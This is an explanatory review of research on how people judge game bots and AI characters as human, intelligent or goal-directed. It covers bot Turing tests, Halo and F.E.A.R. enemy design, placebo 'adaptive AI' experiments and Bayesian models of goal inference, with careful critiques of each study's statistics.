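With invented weights, if an expert with a weight of 4 rates a bot 2 and a novice with a weight of 1 rates it 5, the plain average is 3.5, but the weighted average is (8 + 5)/5 = 2.6. On the believability index, the bots scored as believable as the humans. With only 20-second clips and 20 viewers, the test would have missed many differences.

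Giving experienced players' judgments more weight improves a test only if those players are better judges, and the platform and navigation tests gave conflicting results on that. Weighting also does not remove response bias, since experts can be as suspicious as anyone else.

Even and colleagues studied expertise directly at a contest they organized at a French AI conference. Sixty people from the AI research community each played *Unreal Tournament 2004* one-on-one against three bots and one other participant. Assuming each verdict added or subtracted one point in the published scores, judges called the humans human about 69 percent of the time and the bots human about 37 percent of the time. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.8, with almost no bias toward either verdict.

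Even and colleagues then compared the ten best judges, who had identified all four opponents correctly, with the ten worst, who had been wrong at least three times. Judging ability was linked to the type of games people played (p = 0.024). The best judges tended to play shooters and action games, while the worst preferred games with little fighting, such as racing and sports. How often people played had no significant effect (p = 0.3), though Even and colleagues describe the best judges as regular players.

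Some newcomers to shooters were startled when an opponent jumped on being spotted. Regular players do this all the time because a jumping target is harder to hit in the head. Someone who doesn't know that may mistake a normal human habit for a programming error.

But four verdicts are too few to identify a good judge. If all 60 judges had been equally good, with the accuracy just calculated, about 11 would have got all four opponents right by luck, and about 8 would have got at least three wrong. Those numbers are close to the sizes of the two groups, so some of the "best" judges were probably lucky. The p-value of 0.024 is also fairly weak evidence, because the researchers had looked at several gaming habits. A better study would give each judge dozens of opponents and check whether the people who did well on the first half also did well on the second.

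### Hiding the question

People who know that they are judging may play differently. Even and colleagues first tried to avoid this by hiding the purpose of the test. They told 16 engineering students only that the experiment was about video games, and after each match asked ten questions about the music, the map, the length of the match and the opponent. Eleven students worked out the purpose anyway, and five said that they had changed the way they played. (The published percentages, 61 and 28, would fit 18 participants rather than 16.)

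In a later experiment, Even and colleagues added a report form to *Unreal Tournament 2004* instead of asking for verdicts during play. Online games usually let players report one another for cheating or abuse, and the reasons on this form included automatic aiming, extra resistance to damage and the use of bots. The researchers falsely told 17 participants that some players might have access to a cheat. Ten participants each played against one human and two bots, while the other seven played only against humans.

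Participants who met bots filed 2.7 reports on average and the others filed 1.0, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). About 85 percent of the reports in the first group were against bots. Each participant in that group faced two bots and one human, so an individual bot drew about three times as many reports as an individual human. Even and colleagues say that players reported bots five times as often as humans, but that figure doesn't adjust for there being twice as many bots to report.

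The participants did no better than chance when asked afterwards how many bots they had met. Those who had faced two bots guessed 0.6 on average, and those who had faced none guessed 0.7. So players may react to something odd in a bot's play without concluding that it is a bot. Players' reports are still hard to interpret, because players might accuse an unusually good human of automatic aiming and not complain about a dull bot that never wins.

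The change of method may also have reversed a ranking. A Human Guy, the bot that won the French contest, copies the people it meets. It drew twice as many reports as AOP, which had come third. Even and colleagues suggest that copying works when opponents are busy judging, because the bot then seems to be judging too, but looks strange in an ordinary match. This fits what is known about MirrorBot, but with only ten participants the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2).

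Even and colleagues were most encouraged to find that participants who filed more reports rated the bots as less believable (r = −0.69). They took this as a sign that reports can measure believability without disturbing the game. But participants who had met no bots also rated the bots' believability, and their ratings showed much the same correlation with their reports (r = −0.74, p = 0.058). The bots' behavior can't explain the correlation in this group, and a more likely explanation is that more suspicious people both file more reports and give lower ratings.

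## Player studies of opponents that seemed intelligent or human

Most computer-controlled enemies aren't presented as human players. Players know that the aliens in *Halo*, a 2001 shooter from the studio Bungie, are part of the program, but Bungie still wanted them to seem clever. A studio can try to make enemies seem clever without improving the program that makes their decisions. It can let them live longer, write lines for them to shout, or tell players how clever they are.

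### Tougher enemies seemed more intelligent

In *The Illusion of Intelligence*, a 2002 talk for game developers, Butcher and Griesemer explained how Bungie designed *Halo*'s aliens. In their notes, online as *They're Random, Baby!*, they warn that they have no tips for making enemies intelligent because "we don't know how to do that". They could only help make enemies appear intelligent.

Bungie checked the appearance with playtests. According to *They're Random, Baby!*, each one brought in 25 to 35 people who had never played the game and weren't especially keen gamers. They played for an hour and then filled in a survey. The talk gives results from one playtest with weak enemies and one with tough enemies:

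| Players' opinion | Weak enemies | Tough enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Too easy | 36% | 0% |
| About right | 52% | 92% |
| Too hard | 12% | 7% |
| Enemies not intelligent | 20% | 0% |
| Enemies somewhat intelligent | 72% | 57% |
| Enemies very intelligent | 8% | 43% |

The talk doesn't give the number of players in these two playtests, but the percentages fit 25 for the weak enemies and 28 for the tough ones. If so, the number who found the enemies very intelligent rose from 2 in 25 to 12 in 28. The gap of 35 percentage points is unlikely to be chance, since its standard error is about 11. The slides list the result under "lifespan", which suggests that the tough enemies mainly took longer to kill, but Bungie may also have changed other parts of the game between the playtests.

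One explanation, from Game Developer, is that enemies on *Halo*'s hardest setting have more health, so they live longer and players see more of the clever things they can do, such as running for cover. But the players may also have judged by the result of the fight. According to the speakers' notes, players assume easy enemies are dumb, and someone who keeps losing may assume the winner is intelligent. An enemy that was hard to kill but just stood there would separate these explanations, since it would beat players without showing them anything clever.

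Whichever is right, looking intelligent and looking human depend on different things. In the first BotPrize, judges often suspected good players of being bots.

The playtesters also mistook a deliberate pause for a bug. In early versions, the aliens paused briefly between seeing a player and recognizing an enemy, so that the player could shoot first or retreat. Playtesters said this made the aliens look dumb, so Bungie removed it. People also need a moment to recognize a threat, and several bot makers added pauses to make their programs look human. But *Halo*'s players, who weren't judging whether a person controlled the aliens, saw the delay only as a slow reaction.

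At first, no playtester noticed that small aliens called Grunts run away when one of their leaders, an Elite, dies. Bungie then made every Grunt run away every time, waving its hands above its head and screaming, and had one of them shout "Leader Dead, Run Away!" half the time. The speakers still guessed that fewer than a third of players connected the Grunts' flight to the Elite's death.

Players readily saw purposes that weren't there. *They're Random, Baby!* explains that they would assume a group of aliens knew it was protecting a power switch until the aliens proved to be just standing around. The designers "mostly faked" such strategic goals. The same program could also look clever or stupid depending on the layout of the level. *They're Random, Baby!* recommends connected spaces, where an enemy can flank the player, because there is nothing intelligent to do in a corridor.

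### Plans that nobody programmed

The soldiers in *F.E.A.R.*, a 2005 shooter, planned much more than most game enemies, but players also credited them with plans they didn't have. *Three States and a Plan* (Orkin, 2006) describes how the program worked.

Each enemy has a set of goals, ranked by priority, and a set of actions. An action has preconditions, which must be true before the enemy can perform it, and effects, which become true afterwards. Suppose a soldier's top goal is to kill the player, but his gun is empty. Firing would achieve the goal but requires a loaded gun. Reloading meets that precondition, so the program can plan for the soldier to reload and then fire. Or the soldier could run up to the player and hit him.

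The program chooses between plans by giving every action a number and looking for the sequence with the lowest total. With made-up numbers of 2 for reloading, 3 for firing, 4 for running up and 2 for hitting, the soldier would reload and fire, for a total of 5, rather than run up and hit, for a total of 6. The program searches with A*, which Baumgarten's *Mario* bot used to find a path, but it searches through possible states of the world instead of positions on a map.

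If a plan fails, the program records why and searches for another. In Orkin's example, the player holds a door shut with his body. The soldier tries the door, then kicks it, and finally dives through a window. Nobody wrote that sequence in advance. An observer who thought the soldier was looking for another way to reach the player would have been right, because the program was searching for one.

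A character can also have a goal that its behavior doesn't reveal. Orkin describes giving a soldier, an assassin and a rat the same two goals, to kill the player and, as a lower priority, to patrol. The soldier shoots. The assassin clings to a wall and then jumps down to attack with his fists. The rat has no action that could hurt anyone, so its program never finds a plan for killing and falls back on patrolling. Someone watching the rat would have no reason to suspect it had the same goals as the assassin.

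Players made mistakes when they judged the soldiers as a group. A separate part of the program sorts nearby soldiers into squads and can give a squad one of four simple orders: move to cover while one member fires, advance to closer cover in the same way, move in single file, or search an area in pairs. A soldier may ignore the order if something more urgent comes up, such as a grenade.

The list contains no order to outflank the player, attack from two sides or retreat. But if the player's fire makes a soldier's cover useless, the squad may order him to the only other cover he knows about. If a wall blocks the direct route, he takes a back way and comes out at the player's side, which looks like flanking. When two soldiers advance to closer cover and the nearest spots happen to be to the player's left and right, they seem to be attacking from two sides on purpose.

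A soldier who meant to outflank the player could take the same route, so we can't tell what he was doing by watching once. We could find out with a counterfactual replay, which runs the scene again with one fact changed, such as adding a gap in the wall. A soldier who only wanted cover would go straight through the gap, while one who wanted to surprise the player would still have a reason to go round.

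### What the soldiers' lines add

The soldiers in *F.E.A.R.* talk to one another, and Orkin reports that a player on an internet forum was impressed that they seemed to understand what they heard: "they actually DO what they're told!" In fact, the program chose the squad's actions first and then picked lines to match.

The developers wanted players to notice the coordination, and a line of dialogue chosen afterwards can still be accurate. A soldier who stays put under fire looks stupid, so the game has him shout "I've got nowhere to go!" This is true, because the program has found no better position. But when the last survivor of a squad calls for reinforcements, the game has no way to send any. The level is full of enemies, so the player soon meets more and assumes they came in answer to the call.

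To the player, these two lines are equally convincing because both fit the situation and what happens next seems to confirm them. Orkin's team still had to make sure that lines fit, because they were separate from the planning system and could play at the wrong time. For example, a soldier had no reason to ask an ally "What's your status?" just after the ally had lost his limbs in an explosion.

Orkin is a good authority on what the program did but gives much less evidence about what players believed. One forum post and a generally warm reception don't show how many players thought the flanking was planned.

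Players can also suspect coordination and be partly right. Švelch studied how players judged the monster in a game based on the *Alien* films. Some thought it unfair that the monster had information its senses couldn't have given it, and they saw the work of the "AI Director", a separate part of the program, as collusion between the monster and the game. "Collusion" wrongly suggests a plot between two minds, but these players had correctly noticed that the monster wasn't relying on its own senses.

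### The same opponent, introduced as a person or a program

*Halo* and *F.E.A.R.* changed what players saw and heard. To measure the effect of prior belief, researchers have to keep the game the same and change only what they tell people about it.

Hingston describes two such experiments. Weibel and colleagues (2008) had everyone play *Neverwinter Nights*, an online role-playing game, against a computer, but tricked one group into thinking their opponents were people. That group reported more enjoyment, engagement, immersion and "flow", the feeling of being fully absorbed in an activity. Lim and Reeves (2010) measured players' bodily responses and found that players were more aroused when told the other character was a person's avatar than when told it was a computer-controlled agent, even though the interactions were otherwise identical.

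Hingston's summary gives no sample or effect sizes, so it shows only the direction of these effects. The two measures support each other, because players might exaggerate their enjoyment on a questionnaire to please the researchers, but a bodily response is harder to fake. Arousal is a crude measure, though, because it doesn't distinguish pleasure from nerves about being watched. The experiments fit the argument by Togelius and colleagues that people enjoy human opponents partly because they believe someone is there. If that is right, a studio could make unchanged bots more enjoyable by falsely telling players they are human.

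Ordinary play can also look impressive when players know the opponent is a bot. Kotaku Australia's reviewer of *Halo Infinite*, a much later game in the series, described a moment that felt like playing against a person. It stood out because the opponent was a bot, and would hardly have been worth noticing in a match with humans. The reviewer wasn't sure how much of the bots' cleverness was real and how much came from players giving them too much credit.

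### An adaptive game that didn't adapt

Denisova and Cairns (2015), in *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games*, told players about a feature that didn't exist. Twenty-one students each played two 20-minute sessions of *Don't Starve*, a game about gathering materials and surviving monsters in a randomly generated world. The researchers said that one session had "adaptive AI", which would adjust the world to the player's skill, but both sessions used the ordinary game. They kept the explanation vague and varied whether the supposedly adaptive session came first or second.

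After each session, the students answered a questionnaire on immersion, which covers mental and emotional involvement, losing touch with the real world, challenge, and control. Their scores averaged 119.9 for the supposedly adaptive session and 111.9 for the other (p = 0.011). The label accounted for 28 percent of the variation in scores that remained after removing differences between players (partial eta squared = 0.28).

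Each student had compared two sessions and may have gone looking for a difference, so Denisova and Cairns ran a second experiment with 40 other people, who played only once. Half heard the explanation of adaptive AI, and half heard nothing. Their averages were 124.2 and 116.0 respectively (p = 0.019), with a partial eta squared of 0.14. The gap is almost 0.8 standard deviations, which is fairly large by the usual standards in psychology, although Denisova and Cairns call the effect small. With 20 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 15 points.

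The players' descriptions are more informative than the scores. Eleven of the 21 students in the first experiment found the "adaptive" session more challenging, and ten found it less challenging. Some thought the game was putting useful objects nearby, while others thought it was moving them farther away. One player met a spider that ran away on the first night and three that charged on the second, and concluded that not chasing the first spider had made the game change its tactics.

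The claim was so vague that almost anything could seem to confirm it. Players could take an easy session as the game helping them and a hard one as the game raising the challenge. Because the maps were random, the sessions always differed, and players always had differences to explain. To test whether the game was adapting, a player would have needed to play many sessions, some well and some badly, and check whether the world changed accordingly.

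In the first experiment, ten people said the game had learned from their behavior and five said it hadn't, although Denisova and Cairns write that everyone ended up convinced that an AI was adapting to them. The label had a larger effect on people who had never heard of adaptive AI, but there were only five of them.

Players could also see adaptation without being told about it. In the second experiment, players who had heard nothing about adaptation gave an average rating of 3.05 out of 5 to the statement that the game generated things according to their character's needs, compared with 3.90 among those who had been told. The label had a larger effect on whether players thought the game changed when they did too well or too badly, raising the average rating from 1.90 to 3.20.

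The second experiment can't show that the idea of adaptation made players more interested, because the comparison group was told nothing and the announcement of any new feature might have had the same effect. A better comparison group would have heard an equally exciting false claim about something else, such as the weather in the game. Not every expectation has an effect, however. Denisova's thesis reports that players' preference for one visual perspective over another didn't influence their immersion.

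### True and false claims about a timer

Denisova and Cairns (2019), in *Player experience and deceptive expectations of difficulty adaptation in digital games*, varied both the game and what they told players about it. In the first of two experiments, 120 people spent about 90 seconds shooting zombie toys. For half of them, the countdown ran slightly slower when they were doing badly and slightly faster when they were doing well, but the change was too small to notice. The other half had an ordinary timer. Within each half, a third of the players heard nothing about adaptation, a third heard that the timer adapted, and a third heard both that it adapted and how.

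Both the real adaptation and the information increased immersion, with partial eta squared values of 0.16 and 0.08. False information seemed to work about as well as true information, with no detectable difference between their effects (p = 0.88). But with only 20 people in each of the six groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

The information raised players' immersion scores whether or not the timer adapted, so it acted more like a response bias than a gain in sensitivity, to use the earlier terms for judges. The comparison is loose, because players were asked how immersed they felt, not whether the timer had adapted. Still, the players who felt most immersed didn't necessarily have correct beliefs about the game.

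The players given the full explanation of the adaptation were the most immersed, and they were the only informed group that differed significantly from the players who had heard nothing (p = 0.015). Denisova and Cairns had expected that knowing the details would spoil the effect. Telling players only that the timer adapted, which is closest to the vague story of 2015, had a weaker and less certain effect (p = 0.09).

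The information also changed how well people played. Those who had heard nothing averaged 336 points, those who had heard only the claim averaged 408, and those who knew the details averaged 384. Some players tried to use the supposed adaptation to win extra time. This complicates the experiments in which only the label differs, because a player who tries harder after hearing the label gives the same program different input, and it may respond differently. Weibel's players may likewise have fought harder against supposed humans and so had a more exciting match.

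The second experiment, with 60 players, used a longer game with several levels. The adaptive version adjusted the player character's health and attack strength, and the distance at which monsters could detect the character, based on how the player had done so far. Players who expected adaptation were again more immersed, whether or not the game adapted. The effect therefore doesn't depend on a timer that players hardly look at, and it lasted through the longer session.

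### Whether fun is a sign of likeness

Hingston reports an experiment by Soni and Hingston (2008) in which people played a shooter against two kinds of bot. One followed a standard script, and the other used a neural network trained on recordings of human play. The players said which bots they preferred and which were more challenging, predictable, or more humanlike. They found the trained bots both more humanlike and more fun.

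Hingston cited this result in support of judging a bot's quality by how human it appears, but the result doesn't show that players enjoyed the trained bots because they seemed human. The players also found these bots more challenging, and may have enjoyed the challenge itself. Since the same people answered all the questions, those who enjoyed a match might also have rated the bot as more human. To separate these effects, researchers would need scripted and trained bots that won equally often, with some players rating only their enjoyment and others only how human the bots seemed.

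In any case, enjoyment is poor evidence that a bot is humanlike. In the experiment by Weibel and colleagues, people enjoyed the game more when they believed their opponents were human, although the program was no more humanlike for them than for the others. A bot that played exactly like a bored beginner would be very humanlike but no fun. Soni and Hingston's finding is still useful to a designer who only wants players to enjoy themselves, since it doesn't matter to that designer why the trained bots were more fun.

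### Separating the program, its presentation and the player's belief

An opponent's apparent intelligence or humanness can come from the program that makes its decisions, from the way the game presents it, or from what the player already believes. The studies differ in which of these they changed:

| Study | What differed | What players reported or showed |
|---|---|---|
| Butcher and Griesemer | Enemies' toughness | Tougher enemies seemed more intelligent |
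| Soni and Hingston | The bot's program | Trained bots seemed more humanlike and more fun |
| Weibel and colleagues | Belief that opponents were people | More enjoyment and immersion |
| Lim and Reeves | Introduction as a person or a program | More arousal with a supposed person |
| Denisova and Cairns, 2015 | Belief that the game adapted | More immersion |
| Denisova and Cairns, 2019 | Real adaptation and information about it | More immersion from each |

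Only the 2019 experiments varied the program and players' beliefs about it independently, and they measured immersion, not how intelligent or human an opponent seemed. An experiment on perceived intelligence could use *F.E.A.R.*'s soldiers. Some squads would plan to outflank the player, and others would only move to cover. Half the squads of each kind would speak, and half the players would be told beforehand that the soldiers coordinate their attacks, making eight groups. If the speech and the announcement raised players' ratings as much for squads without a plan as for those with one, the ratings would not be evidence of planning.

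The BotPrize kept presentation fairly constant, but it couldn't remove the judges' prior beliefs, because they all knew the match included bots. A player who meets a disguised bot in a commercial game may not suspect anything, so a bot that failed to fool the judges might still fool that player.

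## How watchers infer goals from movement and action

The soldiers in *F.E.A.R.* looked and sounded like people, which may have helped players read plans into their movements. But psychologists have shown with cardboard shapes that people also see plans in figures with no face, limbs or voice. Psychologists have since modeled how an observer infers a goal from a movement.

### Triangles that seemed to fight

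In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle. Part of the rectangle's outline opens and closes like a door. They made the film by moving cardboard shapes a short distance across a glass plate between exposures.

The first group, 34 female undergraduates, saw the film twice. Their instructions, "write down what happened in the picture", didn't mention people. Yet 33 described living beings, mostly people but in two cases birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, a man has arranged to meet a woman, who turns up with another man. The two men fight, and the first man then chases the woman around a room until she escapes. Only one student kept almost entirely to geometry, and even she called the large triangle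 "he" near the end.

Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 students to interpret the movements as the actions of people, then asked them ten questions. All but one described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered, domineering or something similar. Half said that two men were fighting over a woman, while one student saw an angry mother punishing two children for coming home late. These answers are weaker evidence than the first group's because the students had been told to see people and one of the questions presupposed a fight.

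The students' interpretations depended partly on simple features of the movement. When one shape rushes at another and stops on contact, and the other moves off in the same direction, the first seems to have hit the second. When two shapes move in line without touching, the one behind may be chasing or following. Heider and Simmel compare this to two animals running through high grass. We see a chase if a dog is behind a rabbit, but not if a small rabbit is behind a big one.

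The disc's motive was just as ambiguous. It enters the rectangle while the triangles are fighting. Fourteen students in the first group explained why, and 11 of them said the disc was hiding or running for shelter. Two thought the large triangle had pushed it in. Heider and Simmel concluded, "We cannot read off the motivation from the movements themselves." The students had inferred the disc's motive from the fight outside.

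Cardboard has no motives, but the students may have recovered something the filmmakers had put there, as the audience does at a puppet show. Heider and Simmel had arranged the movements, and their own list of scenes includes a fight and a chase because, they explained, a purely geometrical description would be too hard to follow.

The third group's results are harder to explain this way. These 44 students watched the film backward, so nobody had composed the sequence they saw. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more. In some, the small triangle and the disc chased the large triangle, and in others the large triangle led them, in one case to show them a house he wanted to rent out.

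### Predicting a machine by its goals

Attributing a goal to something can be useful even if we doubt that it has one. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, we work out its next move from the state of its parts and the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but far too laborious in practice. From the design stance, we work through its program and assume that everything functions as designed. From the intentional stance, we assume that the computer has certain information and goals, and predict that it will make the best move available. Dennett thought that opponents of the best chess programs already had little choice but to take the intentional stance, because those programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

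*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes how to predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. The watcher works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Someone sneaking past a guard in a game does this without thinking. If the guard has just seen an open door, the player reasons that he ought to believe somebody is inside and that he wants to catch intruders, so the player expects him to go in.

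In 1971, Dennett wrote that his definition of intentional systems didn't say they "really have beliefs and desires", only that we can explain and predict their behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to them. On this view, adopting the intentional stance is a practical choice that implies nothing about consciousness or moral standing, and we can switch stances whenever we like. The same person might take the intentional stance when playing against a computer, the design stance when reprogramming it and the physical stance when repairing it.

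By 1981 Dennett was making a stronger claim, that anything whose behavior is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. He admitted that the stance also works to some extent on clams, thermostats and even lightning, which an electrician had told him always wants to find the best way to ground. Lightning presumably falls short because it has so little behavior to predict.

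On either version of the theory, we can't tell from a successful prediction which goal an agent has, because two goals can lead to the same move. A failed prediction may not rule out the goal we assumed, either. Dennett points out that when people act unexpectedly, we first suppose that they didn't know something, or cared more about something else, before we question their rationality. If the guard walks past the open door, we can decide that he didn't notice it and go on believing that he wants to catch intruders.

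We can also correctly infer a player's goal but misjudge what information the player has, as when an invisible BotPrize judge didn't realize that his opponent could probably still see his name.

### Working backward from a path to a goal

Dennett's steps lead from a goal to an action, whereas an observer usually has to go the other way. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, expressed this as a calculation using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence:

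P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how probable the observer thought the goal was beforehand, and P(actions | goal) is how likely the observed actions would be if the agent had that goal. The observer multiplies the two for each candidate goal, then scales the results so they add up to 1. The scaled result, P(goal | actions), is the probability of the goal given what the observer has seen.

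To calculate P(actions | goal), the model has to plan as the agent would. Baker and colleagues used a maze of squares. A step up, down or sideways costs 1 unit and a diagonal step costs √2, so a sensible agent takes a short route. Real agents aren't perfectly sensible, so the model gives every possible move some chance, in proportion to

exp(−*β* × expected cost of reaching the goal after that move)

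where the expected cost includes the move itself, and *β* sets how consistently the agent picks the best option. With *β* = 2, a move that makes the whole trip 1 unit more expensive is about one seventh as likely as the best move.

This leaves open what kinds of goal the observer considers. Baker and colleagues give the example of a woman walking down the street who stops, turns around and runs back. She may just be moving erratically, or have changed her mind about where to go, or have posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. They built a version of the model for each possibility. For comparison, they also tested a rule of thumb that the agent wants whatever it last moved toward, regardless of the rest of its path.

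They then tested all four versions against people's judgments. In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through mazes with three marked goals and, whenever it paused, rated how likely each goal was. In the second, another 16 saw a longer path and judged which goal the dot had been pursuing at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched complete trips and predicted which of two routes the dot would take from a new starting place. The table shows the correlation between each version's answers and people's, where 1 is a perfect match.

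| Assumption about the agent | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Its goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may have a stop to make on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| It wants whatever it last moved toward | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best version matched people very closely in each experiment, but the rule of thumb did almost as well in the first two. Most of the paths headed fairly directly for one goal, and on those paths the last step was as good a guide as the whole route.

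The most informative paths went around a wall that had a gap in it. Two of the goals lay beyond the wall, one in the upper corner and one in the lower. If the dot went around the wall instead of through the gap, people thought the upper goal nearly twice as likely as the lower one, even when its latest steps fit both equally well, because a dot bound for the lower corner would have taken the shortcut through the gap. When the wall had no gap, the same path gave no evidence of which corner the dot was heading for. Adding a gap in a replay could therefore show whether a soldier in *F.E.A.R.* was trying to outflank the player.

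In the third experiment, people inferred that the dot meant to visit a square when it passed through that square on trips from different starting points, especially if the square was far out of its way. Similarly, someone who passes the same grocery store on the way home from work, the doctor and a meeting across town probably means to go to the store. In 1958, Heider had discussed this pattern, in which different circumstances lead to the same result, as a sign of intention.

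No single version of the model performed best in all three tests, and the best value of *β* varied from 0.5 to 5. The results are good evidence that people reason backward from what a sensible agent would do, but they don't provide a single observer model that applies to any game.

The correlations also measure agreement with people, not accuracy, so a model that perfectly matched observers who were all wrong would score 1. The participants had a lot of help, since Baker and colleagues told them that the dot was an intelligent alien and marked the possible destinations on the screen. Someone watching an unfamiliar bot has to think of the possible goals, and may also have to decide whether the bot has goals at all.

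Any behavior is compatible with infinitely many goals. An observer could explain every wiggle in an agent's path by supposing that the agent wanted to visit each square along it in turn. An observer using Bayes' rule can account for this by giving such elaborate goals a low probability from the start, but still has to decide how low.

### When a thousand runs add nothing

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 95 percent chance that a game character wants a key and a 5 percent chance that it wants the exit. The key and the exit are in the same room, and the character runs there every time. Each run is equally likely under either goal, so Bayes' rule leaves the probabilities unchanged. After a thousand runs, the observer can be very confident that the character will go to that room again, but is still only 95 percent sure that it wants the key.

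Now suppose the designer puts the key in a different room, and the character goes to the exit. The observer thinks this would happen with probability 0.05 if the character wanted the key, since it might get lost, and 0.9 if it wanted the exit. The calculation is:

key: 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475

exit: 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045

P(key | run) = 0.0475 / (0.0475 + 0.045) ≈ 0.51

A single run has lowered the observer's confidence in the key from 95 percent to about 51 percent. If the character goes to the exit again, the same calculation lowers it to about 6 percent. Each such run divides the odds in favor of the key by 18 (0.9 / 0.05), whereas the thousand earlier runs left them unchanged.

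The 0.05 figure applies only if the character knows where the key is. If the key used to lie beside the exit and the character hasn't noticed that it was moved, a character that wants the key will also go to the room with the exit. The run is then about equally likely under either goal, so the observer learns very little from it. The designer could avoid this by putting the key in plain view.

The observer may also not have considered the right goal. Perhaps the character is trying to reach the right-hand side of the map, where the exit happens to be. An observer who never thought of this would grow more and more confident that the character wanted the exit. Repeating the same run can't separate goals that predict the same behavior, as researchers have also found with a trained agent. The designer would have to move the exit to the left to tell the two goals apart.

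### Giving story characters reasons

An observer has to infer a character's goal from its actions. Writers often have to do the same with their own characters, because the plot requires an action and the audience will want to know why the character would do it. *Narrative Planning* (Riedl and Young, 2010) presents a program that invents such reasons.

Their example is a story that must end with a princess locked in a tower and a king dead. An ordinary planning program might have the princess kill the king and then lock herself in the tower. The ending is right, but readers will wonder why she did either. In a better story, the princess might refuse to marry the king because she loves a knight. The king locks her up for refusing him, and the knight kills the king.

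Riedl and Young's planner works backward from the ending to find actions that bring it about, much as the planner in *F.E.A.R.* does. It also requires every action, apart from accidents and involuntary reactions, to belong to a "frame of commitment", which records the acting character, the character's goal, and the actions that serve that goal. Something earlier in the story must also give the character a reason to adopt the goal. If the planner can't fit an action into any frame, it abandons that version of the story and tries another.

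In one example, the planner is given characters from *Aladdin* and must reach an ending in which King Jafar and Jasmine are married and the genie is dead. Jasmine has to love Jafar, so the planner has the genie cast a spell on her. The genie needs a reason to cast it, so Jafar uses a magic lamp to command him. To get the lamp, Jafar orders Aladdin to fetch it, which gives Aladdin a reason to kill the dragon that has it. Finally, the genie frightens Aladdin, who then wants him dead.

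Riedl and Young's planner, unlike the one in *F.E.A.R.*, often starts with an action and searches for a goal that would explain it. Aladdin wants to kill the genie only because the genie has to be dead at the end of the story. Readers who say he killed the genie out of fear have understood the story correctly, but Aladdin's fear played no part in the program's choice of ending.

To test whether the added reasons helped, Riedl and Young had 32 computer science students each read one of two *Aladdin* stories, one from their planner and one from an ordinary planner given the same characters and ending. In the ordinary planner's version, Aladdin kills the dragon and hands the lamp to Jafar, but the story doesn't explain why. The students then rated possible answers to "why" questions from 1 (very bad) to 4 (very good). For example, they might rate the answer that Aladdin killed the dragon because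 Jafar had ordered him to get the lamp.

QUEST, an existing model of how readers answer questions, had already classified each answer as good or poor from the structure of the story. Riedl and Young expected the students' ratings to agree better with QUEST for the story with reasons, and the ratings did. Good answers averaged 3.20 for that story and 2.99 for the ordinary one (p just under 0.06). Poor answers averaged 1.19 for the story with reasons and 1.30 for the ordinary one (p below 0.05).

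The differences are small and the statistical tests lenient, although Riedl and Young call this strong evidence. They used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. With the more usual two-tailed tests, neither result would be significant at the 0.05 level. The two groups also rated different sets of questions and answers, 82 for one story and 52 for the other.

A bigger problem is that the story with reasons includes sentences such as "Aladdin wants the genie to die." The students could read his motive in the text, so the experiment doesn't show that they inferred it from events. Riedl and Young believe the result would have been the same without these sentences, because readers are very good at inferring intentions. But readers that good might also have understood the ordinary story without the planner's help.

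Riedl and Young found that students tended to accept an answer if nothing in the story suggested that the character had acted unintentionally. *Halo*'s designers similarly expected players to assume that the aliens acted on purpose unless something suggested otherwise.

The planner is also unlikely to generate a story in which someone fails several times and keeps trying, because every character who adopts a goal in its stories achieves it. Such persistence is one of the best kinds of evidence for a goal. In *F.E.A.R.*, the soldier's failed attempts to open the door make it much clearer that he wants to get in.

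### Simple programs that seem complex, and the reverse

Observers can also misjudge how complex a program's processes are. In the Eliza effect, which Wardrip-Fruin describes in *Three Play Effects*, a simple process seems complex. Wardrip-Fruin calls the opposite error, in which a complex process seems simple, the Tale-Spin effect, after an early story-writing program.

ELIZA often turned what a person had just typed into a question, and some early users concluded that it understood language. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 2.3*, a draft section of a book, describes playing with the program as a teenager and soon seeing through it. The open-ended conversation that had created the illusion of understanding also let users dispel it. For example, if a user types that ELIZA is going to repeat the sentence as a question, ELIZA does so.

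The illusion lasts longer if people can't explore. In an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, students discussed their problems with a supposed counselor who answered only yes or no, at random. The students still made sense of the answers. Wardrip-Fruin thinks they would soon have noticed the trick if the answers had been random picks from the slightly more varied replies of a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy. Short video clips of game bots may preserve the illusion in a similar way.

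James Meehan's 1976 program Tale-Spin has the opposite problem. In one of its stories, Arthur Bear asks George Bird where to find some honey. The program establishes that Arthur will believe whatever George tells him. It then traces the chain of consequences if Arthur believed there was honey in some place, looking for any that would leave George better or worse off. It finds none, so it decides based on George's personality and has him lie.

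None of this reasoning appears in the story. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 5.4*, quotes another story in which a different bird gets a similar request, and the text says only that she "was inclined to lie". A reader can't tell that choice from a random one. A more suspicious reader of George's story might decide that he was keeping the honey for himself, but that would also be wrong, because the program had found no advantage for him in lying.

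The lie is about as likely if the program chose at random as if it reasoned its way there, so by Bayes' rule we can't tell from the text which happened. In a longer conversation, ELIZA gives replies that something that understood language would be very unlikely to give. Tale-Spin's users could only choose from menus, and no choice would have revealed the reasoning.

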